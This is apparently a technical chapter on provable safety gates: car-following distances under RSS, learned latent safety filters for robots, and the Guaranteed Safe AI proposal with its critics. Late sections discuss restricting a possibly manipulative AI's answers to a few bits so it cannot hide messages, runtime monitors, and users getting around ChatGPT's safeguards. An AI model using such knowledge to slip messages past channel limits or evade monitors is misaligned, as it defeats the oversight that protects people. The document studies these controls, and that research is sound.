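Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car stops in 56.25 m, and the rear car covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s before it starts to brake. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at no less than 4 m/s², it needs up to another 124 m to stop, so the safe distance is about 83 m. Raising that guaranteed minimum to 6 m/s² reduces the braking distance to 82.7 m and the safe distance to about 42 m.

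When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make a "proper response": it may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. A car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the computation small. Pek and Althoff objected that RSS lacked a formal specification. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since supplied one for cars following one another and proved, with a theorem prover, that the rule prevents collisions between them.

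### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

Engineers can test the rear car's brakes, so raising its assumed braking rate from 4 to 6 m/s² may halve the distance without losing soundness. But b_f is an assumption about another driver's car. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 45 m, and a rear car that kept exactly the 42 m gap could hit it at about 42 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. With no limit on b_f, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary. In the example, the safe distance would rise from 42 to 98 m, even with the better brakes.

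The problem is clearer in merging. If a 5 m car needs the safe distance both ahead and behind, it can enter a lane moving at 30 m/s only through a gap of at least 89 m, or 201 m with no limit on b_f. In a lane carrying 2,000 cars an hour at that speed, the average distance from front bumper to front bumper is 54 m. Even with b_f limited, the car must therefore wait for an unusually large gap or for another driver to make room.

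Designers therefore limit the model to what people can reasonably expect of each other. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, specifies a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of common driving scenarios. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions concern how other road users move, and they should help the vehicle drive safely without restricting it unnecessarily. IEEE (2024) then published a guide to choosing values for the assumptions, updating them as a scene develops and validating them, but cautioned that following it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. IEEE amended the standard in 2025.

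Engineers still have to choose values for the RSS parameters. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, calls the values it gives "only suggestions and open for discussion". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Traffic recordings can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but they cannot determine what frequency is acceptable.

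### What caution costs in traffic

As a rough estimate from the formula, if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the safe distance at 30 m/s, a lane would carry about 2,310 cars an hour with the 42 m gap and 1,220 with the 83 m gap.

Simulations of other automated-driving methods also show reduced road capacity. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) found that one way of controlling automated cars reduced capacity significantly until they made up the majority of traffic. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models drivers who exploit automated cars by cutting in front of them. The automated car then needs time to restore its gap, and the estimated capacity loss rises from about 1% if each cut-in disturbs traffic for 5 seconds to about 9% if it does so for 25 seconds. Neither study tested RSS or occupancy sets, but a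 gate that requires a large gap could encourage the same behaviour, because each time the car drops back it leaves room for another to cut in.

### The case for and against narrower limits

Some narrowing of the worst case is unavoidable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. It could rule this out only by staying parked. They also argue that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. Written limits on what other road users are assumed to do at least give regulators something definite to examine and change, and after a crash, investigators can check whether someone exceeded them.

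Narrower limits also change what the proof guarantees. Pek and colleagues prove "legal safety", which means that the car causes no accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. This guarantee does not cover someone who steps into the road illegally, and that person can still die. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, but their own method assumes that people obey traffic laws, which people also break. Their method has the advantage of adapting to violations it has detected, though it cannot guarantee that it will detect them in time.

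Responsibility can also be hard to assign. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that RSS can give questionable results when a vehicle departs from the proper response in a way that helps other road users. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check on who is responsible for a conflict. Its main reference is a model linked to a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. This is partly because that model brakes gradually, as human drivers do, while RSS switches between safe and unsafe.

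Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one fatality in a billion hours of driving. They reject road testing as a way to show this because it would take about 30 billion miles and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A proof avoids that test only if its assumptions hold. The proof alone meets the target only if other road users exceed the assumed limits with fatal results less than once in a billion hours. Confirming that from traffic data would take about as much driving as the test they rejected. The data would remain valid after many software changes, but people may behave differently around automated cars, as the drivers who cut in front of them do. The limits also cover only how people move, and a later section discusses whether anything similar could cover human psychology.

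## Safety filters built on learned latent world models

For each gate described so far, an engineer chose which quantities to track, such as a water level or the positions of cars. No such list exists for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. Whether the sweets spill depends on how the bag folds, where the gripper holds it and how the sweets have settled, and nobody has usable equations for all of that. A latent safety filter is a gate that works from camera images and learns from recordings which quantities to track, how they change and what counts as a failure.

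### Computing safety inside a learned model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter from three trained parts. An encoder turns camera images and joint readings into a latent state z, a list of numbers that summarises the scene (544 numbers in one of their models). A latent dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A failure classifier, ℓ, gives each latent state a score, which is negative if the state counts as a failure. For the experiment with a bag of sweets, the researchers labelled recorded images by hand according to whether anything had spilled.

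The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened, whereas the filter has to act while the spill is still avoidable. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compute a safety value V for each latent state from the safety Bellman equation,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after action a. The value of a state is its own score or the best value the robot can reach with its next action, whichever is lower. Applied step after step, this makes V(z) the lowest score along the best future available from z. Suppose a tilted bag scores 0.4, an upright bag 1 and a spill −1. If the robot can still set the tilted bag upright and keep it there, V is 0.4. If it has jerked the bag so hard that every action ends in a spill, V is −1, although no sweets have fallen yet.

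The states with V of at least zero correspond to a shield's winning region. However, a shield accounts for every move that its model allows the environment to make, while the latent filter uses a single predicted next state or, if the dynamics are random, the average of V over the predictions. A designer could instead use the worst of several samples, as Nakamura and colleagues mention, but the calculation would still not over-approximate what can happen.

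An exact solution is infeasible with hundreds of latent dimensions, so reinforcement learning approximates it, using short sequences generated by the world model instead of real trials. It trains one network to estimate V and, if the robot's actions are continuous, a second to pick the action with the highest value. The highest-value action serves as the fallback.

Before each step, the filter predicts the latent state z′ that would follow the proposed action. The robot carries out the action if V(z′) is above a threshold ε, and the fallback otherwise. In theory ε can be zero, but designers often set it higher to allow for numerical errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the robot.

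### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

The first test was a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The latent filter classified about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of the safe states as unsafe. Its fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller could do so. A filter trained in the same way on the car's true position and heading avoided it from 246.

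In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. A competing method that limits the estimated risk of each action reduced failures to 22%, but only with a threshold so strict that the green block was still in place at the end of 70% of the trials.

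The real robot handled an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained its world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of clean lifts and 150 of spills. They then trained a controller to lift the bag badly, by its closed end, using demonstrations in which they had sealed the opening. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single Skittle each. A well-trained controller lost one Skittle in 15 lifts with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

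The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder gave the new bags latent states similar to those of the old one, while the latent dynamics had not been trained on how the new bags move.

The paper states that the method has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value estimate may all contain errors. In the ACAS Xu analyses, engineers supplied the equations and the definition of a collision, and a verifier bounded what the network could do. Here, a trained world model replaces the equations, a trained classifier replaces the definition of a collision, and a trained value estimate replaces the verifier's bound, so all three depend on data.

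### How a false prediction gets approved

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) defines a hallucination as an output that looks plausible but no longer matches reality. It can start in the encoder, the dynamics or the decoder, the part of some world models that turns latent states back into images. Later stages pass on and amplify earlier errors.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model's hallucination can make a safety filter fail. A simulated car must avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the world model's training data contains no recordings of a car entering the rectangle. When they gave the model a series of actions that steers the car into the rectangle, the predicted images showed the car approaching it and then suddenly in a safe position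 elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction computes a high safety value and lets the car drive into the rectangle.

The jump happens because the network has learned to produce latent states like those in its training data, so it tends to predict a familiar-looking state even when its input is unfamiliar. The safety value makes this problem worse because it takes the maximum over actions. If 20 actions lead to a crash and the model wrongly predicts an escape for one of them, the state counts as safe, and the fallback will choose that action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same problem in planners, which can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

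Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the car's training data, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

Removing hallucinations would not make a model sound. *MEND* (2026), which presents a method for detecting and correcting them, counts a predicted sequence as free of hallucination if the true dynamics could produce every state in it. Soundness requires the converse, that the model's predictions include every state the true dynamics could produce. The chess model's legal moves in the first section illustrate the same difference. A model that always predicts that the gripper holds has no hallucinations by *MEND*'s definition, but it is unsound because the gripper sometimes slips.

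### UNISafe: treating disagreement as a failure

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, makes the filter avoid transitions that the world model's training data cover poorly. They train an ensemble of five or ten extra networks, each with different initial random weights, to predict the next latent state from the same recordings. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, but their predictions may diverge where data are missing because little constrains them there.

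Each network predicts a probability distribution, and UNISafe measures their disagreement as

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same wide spread of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The outcome is random, but the networks agree on how random. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, the average is much more spread out than any single prediction, and u is large.

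UNISafe then replaces the failure score with

min{ ℓ(z), c(τ − u) },

where τ is a threshold and c a positive constant. The new score is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if the disagreement exceeds τ. The safety value uses this score at every predicted step, so the fallback learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations in advance.

The ensemble's disagreement has to depend on the action as well as the state, because a hallucinated state looks ordinary once the model has jumped to it. Seo and colleagues tested this with a car, using training data that contained no failures. When the detector checked only whether the predicted state was familiar, the filter classified 44% of the unsafe states as safe. With the ensemble, it misclassified 5%.

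To set τ, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a threshold from held-out examples. For a robot playing the block-stacking game Jenga, they held out 30 recordings. Each recording's score is the level that 90% of its transitions stay below, and τ is the 28th smallest score. If a new recording comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places among the others. Only three of those places are above the 28th score, so the chance that the new score exceeds τ is at most 3/31, or 9.7%. So with at least 90% probability, at least 90% of the transitions in a new recording from that source stay within the threshold.

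This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the calibration uses only familiar data. Seo and colleagues had no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions and claim no such guarantee for them. A badly trained ensemble that always reported zero disagreement would meet the guarantee but detect nothing. Five networks that shared a mistake could also meet the guarantee while failing to detect that mistake. Seo and colleagues also warn that a prediction can be wrong even where the data are plentiful.

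The threshold τ therefore trades accepting unsafe states against rejecting safe ones. In the test without failure data, raising τ by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 5% to 56%. Lowering τ by 0.3 instead reduced that share from 5% to 3%, but also reduced the share of safe states recognised as safe from 93% to 85%.

### Block plucking and Jenga

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

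| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without an ensemble | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, measuring randomness and disagreement together | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures but replaced more than a third of the actions. The last row shows why it separates disagreement from randomness, since a filter that avoids both is slightly safer but leaves many more attempts unfinished. With a different controller, trained to imitate demonstrations, 51% of runs failed under the latent filter without an ensemble, compared with 44% under no filter. UNISafe reduced failures to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

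Seo and colleagues recorded 720 attempts at Jenga with a real robot, 90 of which failed. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the earlier latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Every replayed sequence was dangerous, so this test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt safe play. The blocks also started in the same arrangement each time.

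In some situations outside its training, UNISafe stops the robot and requests human help if the ensemble's predictions disagree even for the fallback action. Stopping works for Jenga, where a motionless arm is usually harmless, but would not help a robot that has already jerked the bag too hard.

Much of the benefit comes from making up for missing data. In the car simulation, when only 50 of 1,050 recordings could include failures, the earlier filter classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified 5%. With 500 such recordings, the two were equally accurate. However, unfamiliar states can also be safe. Driving off the edge of the map was safe but absent from the data, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there during training, which would not be possible for a robot with only a camera.

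Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, correct the safety value while the robot is running. Their method compares predictions with what the robot then observes, estimates the model's error and adjusts the value to allow for it. This can make a filter less overconfident, but only after the robot has observed prediction errors.

### States that share one latent value

An encoder compresses, so it can map several real states to the same latent value, and the filter must then give them all the same verdict. In the terms of the first section, the encoder is an abstraction map, and the concretisation of a latent value is the set of real states that produce it. Researchers on latent filters call this set a fiber. A sound filter can accept a latent value only if every state in its fiber is safe.

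*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent safe set as the latent values to which the encoder maps no unsafe state. A single unsafe state therefore excludes every state that shares its latent value. A classifier trained on examples may instead accept that value because most of the examples mapped to it were safe.

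Lutkus and colleagues also work out how much room a latent proof must leave for errors in the dynamics. The proof uses a barrier function φ, a safety score that the controller never lets fall faster than rφ per second, where r is a positive constant. As φ approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing, so φ never becomes negative. This holds in the model. Suppose the real latent state can move differently from the prediction by up to e per second, and φ changes by at most L for each unit of latent distance. The real score can then fall faster than planned by up to Le, and φ may sink as low as

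−Le/r.

It can sink no further, because at that level the controller raises φ at least as fast as the error can lower it. With L = 0.5, e = 0.8 and r = 4, the score stays above −0.1. The system is safe if every latent value that scores at least −0.1 belongs to the latent safe set. For a proof, e must cover the worst error anywhere in the region, and test data reveal only the worst error so far. (The section on security tests returns to learned abstractions with a measured error.)

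A latent model can make no prediction errors and still leave out information needed to detect a danger. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated cart that balances a pole on a 4 m track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change but drops the cart's position and speed. This doesn't make the latent predictions less accurate, because without friction the pole's motion depends only on its own state and the force on the cart. Two runs started with the same pole angle, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with it 1.5 m away and moving outwards. The latent states and actions were identical throughout, so no monitor that reads only those could tell the runs apart. Yet one cart left the track after 9 seconds, and the other left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

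Mootz and colleagues measure this problem with the fiber defect, which is the largest amount by which true safety can drop from a chosen reference state to any other reachable state on the same fiber. If D is the largest defect on any fiber, and φ never overstates the safety of the reference states, they prove that

true safety ≥ −(Le/r + D).

A designer has to build both margins into the filter. Whether D is finite depends on what happens to the information the encoder drops. If the hidden quantity dies away by itself, as a vibration can, D is finite and the filter has to be somewhat more conservative. If it grows without showing up in the latent state, and safety falls without limit as it grows, no latent certificate exists. For linear systems, engineers can check which case applies before training a filter if they know the equations.

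Prediction error, the usual measure of a world model's quality, can miss this problem entirely. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of small encoders for the cart. One encoder in each pair had an extra training goal, which was to let a simple formula recover the cart's position from the latent state. The latent dynamics of these encoders had a somewhat larger average error (1.29 against 0.96), but their median estimated defect was 0.03 instead of 0.80. True safety in this test runs from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at either end, so a defect of 0.80 is most of the range. After both margins were subtracted, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra goal still had some region that a proof could cover, while none of the 29 ordinary encoders in the comparison did. These figures are estimated from samples, so they can be used to identify a poor encoder but not to certify a good one.

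### Measuring how many safe actions a latent forces a filter to refuse

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, instead compute an overlap using only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and a label for whether the result was safe. They group similar latent values and actions into cells, because two camera recordings almost never produce exactly the same latent value. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe transition.

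Take three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 40 |

Of the 100 safe transitions, 40 share a cell with an unsafe one, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse cells B and C to avoid accepting any unsafe transition, so it also refuses those 40 safe ones. In general, such a filter must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe transition, including all the safe transitions in those cells, but it can accept every other cell. The overlap is therefore the lowest share of safe transitions that a filter of this kind can refuse while accepting no unsafe transition in the data. If the filter accepted B, it would refuse only 10% of the safe transitions but accept 2 of the 42 unsafe ones.

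The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It would be zero if every transition had its own cell, so it is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball must reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block that is visible to the camera. An action counts as unsafe if the ball hits something during the action or while braking afterwards.

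The first design applies a classifier to the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. For each design, conformal prediction set the threshold so that the filter would accept an unsafe action with probability at most 2%.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
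|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Labels added to its training | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The trained filters block fewer safe actions than the overlap because their classifiers can separate transitions within a cell. With the separate-encoder filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, but collisions occurred in about 7% of episodes, compared with 4% and 1% for the other two filters. Without a filter, 48% of episodes ended in a collision.

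Mootz and colleagues tested what each encoder had dropped using 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The block was in the images, but the encoder had discarded it. Adding the labels to training helped in only 10% of pairs, while the separate encoder's filter classified both scenes correctly in 86%. A separate encoder cannot recover anything the camera doesn't capture, such as the temperature of a pan. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model.

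### A bound on the average

All three filters met the 2% limit to within sampling error, including the one with no information about the block. That filter accepted 1.8% of unsafe actions overall but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. It still met the limit because walls caused most of the hazards, and it handled those well. A conformal bound limits the average rate at which a filter accepts unsafe actions like those in the calibration data, so the accepted actions may be concentrated in one type of hazard. A sound filter would have to reject every unsafe action, including those that were unsafe because of the block.

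Lowering the limit does not make the bound a guarantee of soundness. With n unsafe calibration examples, the method can set a limit no lower than 1/(n + 1). Mootz and colleagues had 598, so their lowest possible limit was about 0.17%. A limit of one in a million would require about a million independent examples of unsafe actions. Refusals also rise steeply as the limit falls. At a limit of 0.2%, the filter with the separate encoder refused 28% of safe actions, and the one on the ordinary world model refused 67%.

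The bound also requires that new hazards resemble the calibration hazards. The calibration hazards came from random actions, whereas a planner selects actions to reach a goal. If the shortest route to the goal leads past the block, the planner may keep proposing actions that the filter misjudges, and the filter could then accept far more than 2% of the unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's proposals for future work.

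## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Latent safety filters rely on learned models that nobody has proved complete. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want proofs for AI systems far more capable than a robot arm, including systems that could threaten human control. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

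The Guaranteed Safe AI design combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate showing that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification in the world model. As with a simplex design, the AI can stay opaque. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

### "If feasible"

Under the paper's definition, a guaranteed safe system needs a specification that encodes the risks society accepts, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. Its verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model, such as a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with enough computation. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximate those effects.

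Because of those two words, a system can meet the definition with a world model that leaves out something the real world does. The proof then shows only that nothing bad happens in the model. How much more it shows depends on where the model came from, which Dalrymple and colleagues grade on six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design |
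| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have written |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

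The latent world models in the previous section are at level 1. Only the description of level 4 includes soundness. An expert audit at level 3 may find missing behaviour, but it does not prove that none is missing. Level 5 suits specifications that concern only a program's output, such as a rule that it never prints a password.

Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models for known or controllable environments at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because the ACAS Xu equations are hand-written and assume that an aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

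The paper defines a sound abstraction for systems that involve chance. Let X be the set of real states. The real dynamics f gives, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. The abstraction has its own set of states, A, and its own dynamics, g, which gives a distribution over the next abstract state. A relation a links each real state to all the abstract states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

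f ; a ⪯ a ; g.

The semicolon means "and then", and ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side allows. Suppose the real system takes a step and someone then describes the result. Describing the starting state and then letting the model take the step must be able to produce the same description with the same probabilities. This is the soundness condition from the first section, with probability distributions in place of single outcomes.

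The robot on the slippery ledge has a 2% chance of falling as it crosses if the ledge is dry and a 6% chance if it is wet, and it cannot detect water. The model has two abstract states, "good grip" with a 2% chance of a fall and "poor grip" with 6%, and the relation links every real ledge to both. The abstraction is sound because the true distribution is always one of the two that the model allows. A gate with a 5% limit would refuse the crossing even on a dry day, which is a false alarm. A single rate averaged over wet and dry days, such as 3%, would be unsound.

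### What the model declines to predict

The ledge model gives a set of probability distributions without specifying which is correct or how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this imprecise probability. Assigning a 50% chance to each kind of grip would instead be a definite claim about how often ledges are wet. Uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

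Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose that the world model instead list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

Suppose a care robot wants to carry hot soup past a resident. The chance of a scald is 1% if the resident stays still, 2% if she steps back and 30% if she steps into the robot's path. A model that assigns these choices probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% gives an overall risk of about 1.7%, so a gate with a 5% limit allows the action. A model that assigns no probabilities to her choices must use the worst case, 30%, so the gate blocks it. If the robot waits until she is sitting down and the risk is 1% whatever she does, the gate allows the action without any prediction of her behaviour.

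This works only while the set of behaviours stays small enough. If it includes the resident knocking the bowl out of the robot's grip, the gate will never let the robot carry soup near her. The designer then has to exclude some behaviours, as designers of automated cars do when they assume limits on what other drivers will do. The proof no longer covers a resident who behaves in one of the excluded ways.

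### The dispute over useful world models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, attended the workshop where the proposal took shape and became a critic of the proposal. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they directly studied what could go wrong and why.

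Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful in practice, as with the written limits on other drivers, but shifting the problem from the AI's plan to the world model helps only if the model is easier to trust. Models of software often are, because a written standard defines each operation.

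"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such an AI wouldn't show that a sound model is possible. It could correct its plan as it went and would need to predict only what happens along its own path, whereas a sound model must include everything that could follow any action the gate approves.

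Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, largely agrees but considers this irrelevant because the verifier checks the world model, not the large AI's weights. She expects the world model to contain small neural networks at most. The objection would apply if the world model were a large network, since the verifiers in the 2026 competition handled only small ones.

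#### Human psychology

An over-approximation is vacuous if it is so wide that it rules nothing out. Hatfield-Dodds considers it laughable to claim that sound, non-vacuous over-approximations are feasible for the systems the proposal targets. Ammann had written that the approach is meant for AI that may be unsafe to talk to because it can model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had worked on program synthesis asked her how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it.

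Her published position includes no such model. She considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, and less suitable wherever the outcome depends on what individual people do. Crowds can be easier to model than individuals. If each of a million households independently has a 5% chance of running a 2 kW kettle, total demand will almost certainly be within 3 MW of 100 MW. But this calculation assumes that households act independently, which they don't when many of them make tea at the end of the same television programme.

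To guard against a manipulative AI, Ammann relies on restricting what it can communicate. If the AI must supply a solution together with a proof that it is correct and that no other solution exists, it can only give that answer or decline. Its choice then conveys at most one bit of information, which is too little to hide a message in, so there is no need to model the reader. However, most practical problems have many acceptable answers. With 1,023 valid delivery schedules, plus the option to decline, the AI's choice could carry ten bits. Where requiring a unique solution is too strict, Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits. The commenter reasonably asked what fraction of economically valuable work would still be possible under such restrictions.

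#### Physics and biology

Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has symbols for the relevant parts of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked parts of the lander's software but not the rest of the landing, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission. He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting state of a complex system well enough. Researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.

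Ammann replies that a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45, and that prediction may be all the specification requires. The model also doesn't need complete measurements, since a wide set of starting states can cover what nobody has measured. This answers the demand for exact simulation but doesn't explain how anyone would prove the 50-degree limit.

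One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. A simple model of the bat's soft rubber, using three extra springs, was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Because that model has no certified error bound, as Ammann notes, the example shows that a rough model can be useful but not that it can be sound.

Dickson's example from biology is closer to a true over-approximation. The proposal includes gates that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. She argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

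Ammann would check only whether the virus can enter a human cell. A program would pair each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair can, the virus cannot infect anyone, so its effects inside the body don't matter. Ammann admits that the test would also block gene therapies that work by entering cells. To reduce such refusals, she suggests allowing a sequence if a known antibody can neutralise the protein. She considers the full scheme too hard for current technology.

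The test checks pairs of molecules instead of the whole body, a simplification that allows false alarms. But it is sound only if every "no" is correct, and misjudging a single pair may be enough for the program to miss an infectious virus. The test also covers only viral infection. A sequence could encode a toxin, or, as Dickson points out, someone could insert it directly into a cell with gene-editing tools.

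Steve Omohundro, another co-author, favours a simpler gate that allows only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This gate needs no model of the body, because the board has already made the biological judgement. However, it blocks every new sequence until the board has approved it.

#### How far the claim extends

Ammann limits her claim to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, and the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary. This is the most damaging criticism, because a gate on a power grid does not constrain the same AI when it answers questions elsewhere. Ammann responds that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would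 reduce the harm a rogue AI or person could do.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that restricted systems would last. He doubts that explicit, verified code, even when AI develops it, will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. An AI that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer.

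Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Dickson's forecast that AI would arrive too late to make much difference to formal modelling has therefore held up poorly for software. Easier proofs strengthen the link between a model and its analysis, but they do not show that a model of a cell or a person includes everything the real one can do.

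### Do monitors contradict the guarantee?

A runtime monitor compares what a system observes with what its world model predicted, and a fallback takes over if the two differ. Ammann counts on monitors to catch errors in the world model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee.

His objection works against an unconditional guarantee, but a proof about a world model shows only that the system is safe if the model's assumptions hold. Someone can believe the proof and still check those assumptions while the system runs. For some assumptions, this check can complete the argument. The system is then safe either because the assumptions hold or because the monitor detects a violation in time for the fallback to work.

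The robot in the corridor shows what the second half of that argument requires. Its gate approved a three-second drive towards a wall at 3.8 m, but the sloping floor let the robot move at 1.3 m/s, above the assumed maximum of 1.2 m/s. Suppose the robot starts at exactly 0 m, and a monitor with a perfect sensor checks its position once a second.

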